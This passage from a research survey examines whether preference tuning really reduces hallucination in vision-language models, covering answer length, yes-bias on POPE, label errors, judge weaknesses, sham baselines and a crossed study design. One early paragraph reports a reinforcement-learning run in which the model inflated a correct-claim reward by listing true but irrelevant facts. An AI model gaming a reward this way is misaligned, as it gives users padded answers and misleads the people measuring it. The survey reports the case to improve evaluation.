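Here $l$ is the length of an answer. If the rejected answer has 300 words, the chosen one must have between 270 and 330. Dropping every question without such a pair still left 3,700 pairs from about 4,000 questions.

The untuned model averaged 23.5 correct claims per answer. Fine-tuning on the most precise of ten answers, with no limit on length, raised precision but cut this count to 17.5. After DPO with the length limit, the count rose to 25.7, so the DPO model's higher precision didn't come from writing fewer correct claims.

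Counting correct claims can also mislead, because a model can add true statements that don't answer the question. In an early reinforcement-learning run, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he is an immigration attorney, then listing many correct facts about immigration law. When the reward covered precision and the number of correct claims, precision rose to 74.5% and correct claims to 38.3, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. Replacing the reward for the number of correct claims with one for relevance raised that preference rate to 54.4%, with 68.1% precision and 29.0 correct claims.

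The length of the chosen answers also doesn't reliably predict what a model will leave out. Amirloo and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, where the chosen answer is usually the longer one, and the share of known objects mentioned in its captions fell from 68.1% to 64.7%. With 5,000 pairs from POVID, where the chosen answer is usually the shorter one, the share rose from 68.1% to 71.8%. Researchers therefore need to measure how many known objects the tuned model mentions, as well as the length of the answers in the pairs.

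### Separating accuracy from a habit of saying yes

Answer bias, a tendency to say "yes" or "no" whatever the picture shows, can confound yes/no tests, much as short captions can confound captioning tests. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects.

On such a balanced test, accuracy $A$ and the share of "yes" answers $Y$ are enough to work out what the model did with each kind of question. Let $h$ be the share of present objects that it confirms and $f$ the share of absent objects that it wrongly confirms. Then

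$$A = \frac{h + (1-f)}{2}, \quad Y = \frac{h+f}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h = A + Y - \tfrac12, \quad f = Y - A + \tfrac12$$

Saying "no" more often at random can't raise accuracy above 50%. But removing a bias can raise accuracy by letting the model use an ability it already had. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when the object is present and 0.6 when it is absent. It always answers "yes" and scores 50%. Raising the threshold for "yes" to 0.75 would increase its score to 100% without changing the probabilities it assigns.

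### HA-DPO's 35-point gain on POPE

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, report one of the largest gains in this literature. They introduced HA-DPO, whose training pairs come from a model's own descriptions and GPT-4's corrections of them, with both versions rewritten by GPT-4 so that they match in style. The pairs include questions and answers as well as descriptions. On POPE's random questions, MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 51.1% to 86.1%. Applying the formulas above to their reported figures gives the last two columns:

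| Model | Accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers (%) | Present objects confirmed (%) | Absent objects confirmed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, before | 51.1 | 98.7 | 99.8 | 97.5 |
| MiniGPT-4, after | 86.1 | 42.2 | 78.3 | 6.1 |
| InstructBLIP, before | 88.7 | 55.2 | 93.9 | 16.5 |
| InstructBLIP, after | 89.8 | 46.2 | 86.1 | 6.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, before | 89.6 | 51.1 | 90.7 | 11.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, after | 90.5 | 47.1 | 87.7 | 6.6 |

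Before tuning, MiniGPT-4 said "yes" to nearly everything, so we can infer very little from its 51.1% score about what it could see. After tuning, it clearly used the image, since it confirmed 78% of present objects and only 6% of absent ones. We can't tell whether tuning taught it to recognise objects or only stopped it from always saying "yes".

Two other results favour the second explanation. LLaVA-1.5, which already had almost no bias, gained only 0.9 points. Its rate of wrongly confirming absent objects fell by 4.9 points, but its rate of missing present ones rose by 3.0 points. MiniGPT-4's descriptions also hardly improved. The share of sentences with a hallucination, as measured with GPT-4, fell from 47.3% to 44.4%, about the same reduction as for LLaVA-1.5 (36.7% to 34.0%). If MiniGPT-4 had become so much better at recognising objects, its descriptions should have improved far more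 than LLaVA-1.5's.

Zhao and colleagues cite MiniGPT-4's 42% gain on MME as evidence that its general ability improved. But MME also consists of yes/no questions, so the same shift in answer bias would raise both scores. LLaVA-1.5's total MME score fell by 3%.

The low starting point may also depend on the set-up. *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (2024) reports 67.0% accuracy for untuned MiniGPT-4 on the random questions. The model said "yes" for only 66.5% of the objects that were present, so it wasn't saying "yes" to everything. From that starting point, the gain would be about 19 points instead of 35, though the two papers may have used different versions of MiniGPT-4.

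### Sham improvements

The most direct way to test for bias is to create it deliberately and see how much the score rises. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, did this for contrastive decoding, which picks words by comparing the model's predictions for the real image with its predictions for a distorted input and favouring words that the real image supports more strongly. Contrastive decoding involves no preference tuning, so the results don't show that preference-tuning gains are spurious, but the same test would work for preference tuning.

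Yin and colleagues made two sham methods that have nothing to do with hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. They compared both with VCD, a well-known contrastive method, on POPE's random COCO questions. The last two columns again follow from the formulas:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers (%) | Present objects confirmed (%) | Absent objects confirmed (%) |
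|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary decoding* | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
| Sham prompt | 87.6 | 40.2 | 77.8 | 2.6 |
| Sham rule for close calls | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.8 | 4.6 |

The sham rule beat VCD. VCD also made the model confirm nearly four times as many absent objects, the error POPE was built to detect. The model's accuracy rose only because it had been answering "no" too often. On a set of questions where LLaVA already leaned towards "yes", VCD pushed it further that way and lowered its accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

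They found a similar problem when the model picks its words at random according to their probabilities. If it gives "no" a probability of 91% and "yes" 9%, it will answer "yes" about one time in eleven. Contrastive methods include a rule that discards unlikely words, which removes these unlikely answers. On one set of questions, that rule alone raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.6%, and the full VCD method raised it to 78.7%. Preference tuning could produce the same effect if it makes a model's answers less variable, so it is safest to have both models always choose the most likely word.

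They conclude that the gains are entirely unrelated to reducing hallucination. A sham that matches a method's score doesn't prove this, since two different causes can produce the same score. But the captions do support the conclusion, since 21.6% contained a hallucination with ordinary decoding and 25.4% did with VCD.

Three sham baselines would suit preference tuning:

- **For yes/no questions**, keep the untuned model and change how high the probability of "yes" must be before it says "yes". Set this level on separate questions so that the untuned model says "yes" as often as the tuned one, then compare their accuracy.
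- **For descriptions**, ask the untuned model for shorter answers, or cut its answers off, until they name as many objects as the tuned model's do. Then compare both hallucination and coverage.
- **For the training itself**, build pairs from two equally accurate answers and always choose the shorter one. If this lowers hallucination almost as much as the real pairs, accuracy in the pairs contributed little.

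If a tuned model doesn't beat the matching sham, its score is no evidence that it became more accurate.

The shams also help when baselines differ between papers. On the same POPE questions, untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 39% of the time with 87.1% accuracy in Yin and colleagues' tests, and 51% of the time with 89.6% accuracy in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The 2.5-point gap in accuracy is more than twice HA-DPO's gain on the model.

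### Wrong labels

Amirloo and colleagues noticed that most of their models stopped improving on POPE at 86% to 88%, even when they improved on other tests. They reviewed 100 answers marked wrong on POPE and found that the label was incorrect or disputable in as many as 20. One disputed label depended on whether a truck counts as a car.

*RePOPE* goes further by relabelling all 500 of the COCO images. Two people agreed on each new label and set aside unclear cases:

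| POPE's label | Wrong (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| "No" | 1.7 | 4.3 |

Typical errors among the "yes" questions are a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley labelled as broccoli. A model that correctly says "no" to these loses points, so the errors favour models that tend to say "yes". InternVL2.5-26B said "yes" to 54% of the original questions, and after the corrections it dropped from first to tenth of 17 models on average F1. PaliGemma2-3B, which said "yes" to 41%, rose from fourteenth to fourth. Preference tuning often makes models more likely to say "no", so the original labels may understate some of its gains.

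The label errors are also large compared with many reported gains. HA-DPO gives LLaVA-1.5 about 28 more correct answers out of 3,000, while about 140 of the 1,500 "yes" labels are wrong.

The corrected test is no longer balanced, because most of the questions *RePOPE* changed or removed had been "yes" questions. A model that always answers "no" would now score about 57%, so accuracy can reward a bias towards "no". The formulas for $h$ and $f$ don't apply to the corrected test, so researchers should count the two kinds of error directly. Many models score above 90% on both kinds of question after the corrections, so *RePOPE* recommends adding a test with harder absent objects, such as DASH-B.

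### Judges that penalise detail

MMHal-Bench's original judge isn't given the image, so it can mark a correct detail as a hallucination just because the detail is missing from its reference information. It also misses some real hallucinations. Amirloo and colleagues checked 96 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with 21.

Giving the judge the image can turn a loss into a gain. After one model was trained on a mixture of POVID's pairs and pairs sampled during training, its score fell from 2.95 to 2.83 with a text-only judge but rose from 2.75 to 3.10 with a judge that had the image. The trained model also mentioned more of the objects in COCO images than the untuned model (74.5% against 68.1%), so the text-only judge may have penalised it for being more detailed.

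Word lists have a similar weakness. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that AMBER wrongly counted the word "vehicles" as a hallucination, and that such mistakes become more common as answers become more varied and informative. Both kinds of scoring error therefore favour short, plain answers, adding to the advantage short answers already have.

### What to report beside each score

| Type of score | Figures to report with it |
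|---|---|
| Hallucinated objects in descriptions | Words per answer, objects named, coverage |
| Factual precision of long answers | Words per answer, correct and incorrect claims, share of questions declined, a rating of relevance |
| Accuracy or F1 on yes/no questions | Share of "yes" answers, present and absent objects confirmed, results with corrected labels |
| Ratings by a judge | Words per answer, whether the judge sees the image, how often people agree with it |

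Each figure needs a value for the untuned model, measured with the same prompts and decoding. Most of the figures can be computed from answers that researchers have already collected, so reporting them takes little extra work.

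## Designing a study that separates the explanations

In nearly every comparison so far, the models differed in more than how their rejected answers were built. In a crossed experiment, researchers train the same base model on several kinds of rejected answer, keep everything else fixed, and test every tuned model on items built in each of those ways. Hsieh and colleagues did this for CLIP. Nobody seems to have run the full design for preference tuning, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 have run parts of it.

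### Building the training sets

The base model first describes several thousand images, and annotators correct its mistakes. The corrected description is the chosen answer in every training set. Three construction methods then supply three different rejected answers to go with it:

- In the correction set, the rejected answer is the model's original description.
- In the insertion set, another model adds false details to the corrected description.
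- In the masking set, the base model describes the image again with part of it hidden.

When a method fails on an image, for example because the masked description happens to be accurate, researchers should drop that image from all three sets. Deng and colleagues discarded failed edits from only one of their two sets, which left it about 9% smaller than the other and with slightly different images.

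The chosen answers have to stay the same because they can matter more than the rejected ones. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) ranked five answers to each prompt with a reward model and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations. When the chosen answer was always the best of the five, TruthfulQA scores ranged from 58.6% to 62.2% depending on the quality of the rejected answer. When the rejected answer was always the worst, scores ranged from 56.1% to 62.2% depending on the quality of the chosen answer. The untuned model scored 46.8%. But they varied overall quality, and rejected answers built to contain particular errors might matter more.

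The number of pairs, the number of training steps and β should also be the same for every set. The learning rate is harder to standardize, since one value may suit some sets better than others. A fair compromise is to try the same few learning rates for each set and choose between them using errors that none of the three methods produced.

Two studies from 2026 kept most of these factors fixed. *PEA-DPO* (2026) varied only how the rejected image was made. The five methods were hiding 30% of the image's blocks, rotating it, cropping it, blacking it out, and removing the part that mattered for the answer. Removing the relevant part worked best, and a black image did poorly. But the comparison used MMHal-Bench and AMBER and had no tests built in each of the five ways, so it can't show whether each method helps most on tests built the same way. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with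 Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave every labelling method the same two sampled answers for each prompt and used one training configuration throughout. This isolates the effect of the labels but doesn't compare different ways of building the answers.

### Building the tests

For the held-out tests, researchers apply the three construction methods to new images, so each image has one accurate description and three false ones. Each test item pairs the accurate description with one of the false ones. A model passes the item if it gives the accurate description a higher average log-probability per word.

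High scores on such tests may mean very little by themselves. Li, Fan and colleagues (*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, 2026) trained small reward models to prefer a caption to a copy with altered details. When they altered every colour, number and position word they could (13.6 per caption on average) instead of one, accuracy on held-out captions of the same kind rose from 82.0% to 99.6%. Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, a general test of reward models, rose only from 67.3% to 68.1%.

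The unmatched tests must also be somewhat related to the training data. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents learn from earlier tasks, warns that a gain may reflect reuse of a template if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure. If the training and test tasks are unrelated, the lack of a gain shows only that the training contained nothing useful for the test. A hallucination study should therefore include tests that vary in how closely they relate to the preference pairs. A college physics exam is probably too unrelated to be informative.

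The study also needs separate scores for different kinds of error, because similar scores on one benchmark can hide differences between models. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two reward models on different quarters of the same altered captions, divided by how strongly CLIP reacted to the alteration. The two models scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On another benchmark, the second model was better at judging hallucinations (78.4% against 72.0%) but worse on reasoning (56.8% against 63.4%).

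Finally, each tuned model should describe new images as it would in ordinary use. Annotators should then mark the errors without knowing which model wrote each description. This is the most expensive test, but the only one that measures the mistakes users would see.

### A model for the gains

Let $g_{ij}$ be the gain on test $j$ from training on set $i$, measured against a baseline model. We can break it down as follows:

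$$g_{ij} = \mu + t_i + u_j + E\,m_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

- $\mu$ is the average gain without a match.
- $t_i$ is how much better or worse set $i$ is than the average set, on every test.
- $u_j$ is how much easier or harder test $j$ is to improve on than the average test.
- $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the set and the test match and 0 if they don't, so $E$ is the matched excess.
- $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains.

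The $t_i$ add up to zero, and so do the $u_j$. In a full grid where each set matches exactly one test, the least-squares estimate of $E$ is the average matched gain minus the average unmatched gain. If some results are missing, or one set matches several tests, the two can differ, so fitting the model is safer.

The numbers in this table are invented. They are gains in percentage points.

| Training set | Correction test | Insertion test | Masking test |
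|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | **15** | 9 | 4 |
| Insertion | 3 | **17** | 5 |
| Masking | 4 | 5 | **13** |

The matched gains average 15 points and the unmatched ones 5, so the matched excess is 10. In the fitted model, the insertion set's 17-point gain is the sum of 5 for the unmatched average, 0 for the set itself, 2 because the insertion test is easier to improve on, and 10 for the match. The correction set's 15-point gain is the sum of 5 for the unmatched average, 1 for the set itself, −1 because its test is harder to improve on, and 10 for the match. The insertion set has the largest raw gain, but the correction set is 1 point better overall.

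Results from *DUET* (2025), a paper on mixing training data, show why the statistical model needs a term for each training set. The paper reports scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on one data set at a time. Llama scored 86.1% on GSM8K and 43.3% on medical questions after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It scored 71.5% and 49.3% on the same tests after training on medical text from PubMed. The matched excess is 10.3 points. But the maths-trained version also did better on TruthfulQA and on a mix of common-sense and trivia questions, so part of its lead on maths may come from GSM8K being a better training set in general.

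### Adding the rebuilt tests

The 10-point excess in the invented table could reflect narrow skills or shortcuts. To find out which, researchers can rebuild each test with the same kinds of error in the same proportions, but have the same person write both the accurate and the false description. A text-only model should then score close to 50%, as on SugarCrepe.

Using the same writer for both descriptions matters because authorship is a strong cue. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer human captions over a model's captions of the same images. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and when used to pick the best of 16 captions, it chose more hallucinated ones than random selection did. In the correction set, people wrote parts of every chosen answer and none of the rejected ones, so a tuned model could learn this cue.

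The next table continues the invented example. A lead is the matched model's gain minus the other two models' average gain on the same test.

| Training set | Lead on original test | Gain on rebuilt test | Others' gain on rebuilt test | Lead on rebuilt test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 11.5 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Insertion | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Masking | 8.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The correction set kept 9 points of its 11.5-point lead, so the model seems to have learned a real skill with the errors in that set. The insertion set lost nearly all of its lead, which suggests the model learned a shortcut. Its 6-point gain on the rebuilt test isn't evidence of a narrow skill, because models trained on the other sets gained almost as much. The masking set kept about half of its lead, so it probably taught both a skill and a shortcut. The average lead on the rebuilt tests is 4.7 points, but the three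 methods differ too much for the average alone to describe them.

### Training on the chosen answers alone

The first control is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers, which measures how much of a gain comes from extra training on good descriptions. Since all three sets have the same chosen answers, one fine-tuned model can serve as the baseline for the whole grid.

Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone can account for most of a gain. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the best answers to one set of prompts, its TruthfulQA score rose from 46.8% to 57.1%. DPO with the same chosen answers, and rejected answers sampled from the model during training, reached 58.0%. They also show mathematically that DPO behaves much like fine-tuning in this setting when β is small. In the medical study by Kim and colleagues, however, ordinary fine-tuning didn't reproduce the improvement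 in captions, so each study has to run this comparison.

### Swapping the labels at random

Another control keeps the pairs of one training set but picks the chosen answer in each pair by coin flip, so that the labels carry no information about accuracy or style. About half the pairs then push the model away from the false answer and half push it towards the false answer, so training should change little on average. If this control matches the gain from the real labels, the gain doesn't depend on the labels identifying the better answer.

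Li, Fan and colleagues ran a version of this. They sampled answers from a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and trained the same model on pairs of them with DPO:

| How they labelled the pairs | Captions with a hallucination (%) | Hallucinated objects (%) | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Untuned model* | 44.6 | 8.3 | 245 |
| At random | 41.2 | 8.2 | 245 |
| By an automatic check of accuracy | 41.4 | 7.3 | 242 |
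| By a reward model | 39.0 | 7.9 | 228 |

They conclude that the labels added little, which is true of the share of captions with a hallucination, where random labels did as well as checked ones. But the share of hallucinated objects barely changed with random labels and fell by a full point with checked ones. The checked set was also larger, with 3,462 pairs against 1,999, which may explain part of the difference. Random labels lowered the share of captions with a hallucination from 44.6% to 41.2%, but that is only 17 captions out of 500, from one training run, so the apparent benefit could be noise.

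### Pairs with two accurate answers

Preference tuning might raise a model's score on a hallucination benchmark by teaching it the benchmark's format or teaching it to avoid another model's style, even if none of the training answers are false. To test this, researchers can train the model on pairs of accurate answers in the benchmark's format. For a yes/no benchmark, the chosen answer might be "Yes, there is a chair" and the rejected one "Yes, a chair is visible". The training set would include equal numbers of questions whose correct answers are "yes" and "no".

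For the insertion set, the model that normally adds false details would instead reword the accurate answer without changing its meaning, and the reworded version would always be the rejected answer. If this produces the same gain as the real pairs, the false details weren't necessary. Researchers can then swap the labels at random. Any gain that remains must come from the format, because neither style is now rejected more often than the other.

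### Equal practice in the test format

Preference-tuned models may also have had practice with a benchmark's format that the untuned model lacked. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) proposes giving every model the same practice before testing it.

One study compared 56 language models, none of them tuned for chat, on MMLU and GSM8K. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to 0.5 points and were no longer statistically significant.

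To check the method, they deliberately created the same problem. They gave copies of the older models practice and compared them with the originals, finding gaps of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups received further practice, each gap fell to 0.6 points.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended this to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model for five epochs on a benchmark's training data at three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. The model rankings then agreed much more across benchmarks. The average Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.52 to 0.76.

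In a hallucination study, the untuned model and all the controls need the same practice as the preference-tuned models. For example, Khayatan and colleagues' training data included POPE-style questions, so a fair comparison on POPE would require giving their untuned model comparable practice.

But practice can teach more than a format. The 600,000 maths problems presumably taught the older models some maths. Likewise, practice with difficult questions about absent objects could teach the untuned model the same skill that preference tuning taught the others. A real but narrow skill would then look like familiarity with the format. Easy questions, such as whether a close-up of a cat shows a cat or a bus, avoid most of this problem. Practice may also undo some of the preference tuning, so it is best to report scores from both before and after practice.

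### Matching answer length and distance from the starting model

Li, Fan and colleagues' reward-model labels gave the lowest share of captions with a hallucination, but they also shortened captions by 7%. Researchers can prompt each model for descriptions of about 50, 100 and 150 words, plot hallucination rate and coverage against actual length, and compare the models at the same lengths. In training, the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers should be similar in all three sets. Sampling several masked descriptions and keeping the one closest in length to the chosen answer would help.

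Models can also end up at different distances from the starting model, even with the same β and number of steps. Pan and colleagues show that, if the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers. Suppose an answer is twice as likely among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones. With β = 0.1, its weight grows by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, the factor is about 6. Training normally stops long before it reaches this solution, but a construction method that leaves obvious differences between the answers will tend to move the model further. Its larger gain may then come from stronger training, not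 from better pairs.

To correct for this, researchers save each model at several points in training. For each saved version, they sample answers to held-out prompts and average $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers, which estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. They then compare saved versions with the same divergence. Reporting the average per word as well helps because longer answers tend to have a larger divergence. The comparison at equal steps is still useful because it shows what a developer would get from each training set.

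### How many items and training runs

An estimate of the matched excess has two main sources of error. One is the choice of test items, and the other is the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples. For the three-by-three grid, the squared standard error of $E$ is approximately

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{v}{3n} + \frac{\tau^2}{2R}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items in each test, $R$ is the number of seeds for each training set, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of a model's score across seeds. The variable $v$ is the variance, across items, of the matched model's result minus the average result of the other two.

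Suppose each model is right about 70% of the time and the models' results on the same item have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the difference is then about 40 points, so $v$ is 1,600. Suppose also that $\tau$ is 2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point excess at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error can be at most 5/2.8, or 1.79 points. Its square is 3.19. With three seeds, the training runs account for 4/6, or 0.67, which leaves 2.52 for the items:

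$$n = \frac{1600}{3 \times 2.52} \approx 210$$

So 210 items per test are enough for the average excess. Questions about a single construction method need many more:

| Five-point effect to detect | Seeds per training set | Items per test |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess over three sets | 3 | 210 |
| Drop in the average excess on rebuilt tests | 3 | 580 |
| Lead of one training set on its own test | 3 | 1,340 |
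| Drop in that lead on the rebuilt test | 8 | 1,900 |

For the last row, three seeds would not be enough however many items were used, because the variation between training runs alone would exceed the limit. The calculation assumes that a seed's effect on the original test score is uncorrelated with its effect on the rebuilt test score. If the two effects are positively correlated, as seems likely, fewer seeds would be enough.

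These figures also assume one question per image. Questions about the same image add less information than questions about different images. With six questions per image and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of $1 + 5 \times 0.1 = 1.5$, from 210 to 315.

To calculate a 95% confidence interval, researchers can draw images at random with replacement, keeping all the questions and all the models' answers for each image together. They draw seeds in the same way, recompute the excess, and repeat the whole process a few thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For biographies, they would draw people instead of images.

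Li, Fan and colleagues resampled by prompt in this way. When one of their reward models picked the best of 16 captions, the share with a hallucination fell by 5.1 points (interval 3.1 to 7.1). But they had only one seed for that reward model, so the interval doesn't include the variation between training runs. Pan and colleagues averaged most of their results over three seeds.

Adding a fourth construction method would help show whether the pattern holds beyond the first three, which more items and seeds can't do. It would also lower the probability, from one in six to one in 24, that the true pairing has the highest total by chance.

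### From results to conclusions

It makes sense to look at the controls first, because a matched excess that also appears without false answers needs no explanation.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers gives the same gain | The gain comes from the chosen answers or from extra training |
| Randomly swapped labels give the same gain | The gain doesn't depend on knowing which answer is better |
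| Pairs with two accurate answers give the same gain | The format or the writing style is enough to produce it |
| The gain disappears when every model has equal practice | The gain probably comes from familiarity with the format or from a change in answer bias |
| The gain disappears at equal length or equal distance | The model writes less, or the training was stronger |
| The gain beats all the controls and is similar on matched, unmatched and rebuilt tests and on natural errors | General improvement |
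| The gain beats the controls, and the matched lead remains on the rebuilt test | Narrow skill |
| The matched lead disappears on the rebuilt test | Shortcut |
| Gains appear on every constructed test but not on natural errors | The constructed errors differ too much from the model's own mistakes |
| The interval for the excess includes both 0 and 5 points | The study is too small to tell |

Several rows can apply to the same model. For example, if fine-tuning produces 6 points of a 10-point gain, the other rows apply to the remaining 4.

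### A cheaper version with released models

Someone who can't train models can still run part of the design on models that others have released:

1. Choose at least three models tuned from the same base, such as LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose rejected answers were built in clearly different ways.
2. Record which properties each training set shares with each benchmark before looking at any scores.
3. Run the base model and all the tuned ones on every benchmark, with the same prompts and always choosing the most likely word.
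4. Fit the model for the gains, and resample by image to get an interval for the excess.
5. Rebuild the benchmark with the largest matched gain by writing a few hundred new items by hand, and test every model on them.
6. Compare the tuned models with the sham baselines that need no training, such as a different threshold for "yes" or a request for shorter descriptions.

Copying scores from papers would be quicker but less reliable. Zou and colleagues report an apparently uneven gain from ordinary DPO, which raised LLaVA-1.5's POPE accuracy from 84.9% to 87.6% but also raised its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 59.2% to 65.8%. They also report a POPE precision of 79.8% for the tuned model. When half the answers should be "yes", a precision of $p$ limits accuracy to $1.5 - 1/(2p)$, which is 87.3% here, even if the model confirms every object that is present. The reported accuracy and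 precision therefore can't both describe the same answers to a balanced set of questions.

Using one released model per method also means using one training run per method. If scores vary by 2 points between runs, a three-by-three grid can't reliably detect an excess below about 4 points, however many items it includes. Released models usually also differ in their images, prompts and chosen answers, any of which could produce a matched excess. The rebuilt benchmark is less affected by these differences because it compares the same models on two versions of one test. If a model keeps its lead on the hand-written items, it probably has a real skill, but it may not have learned that skill from the rejected answers.
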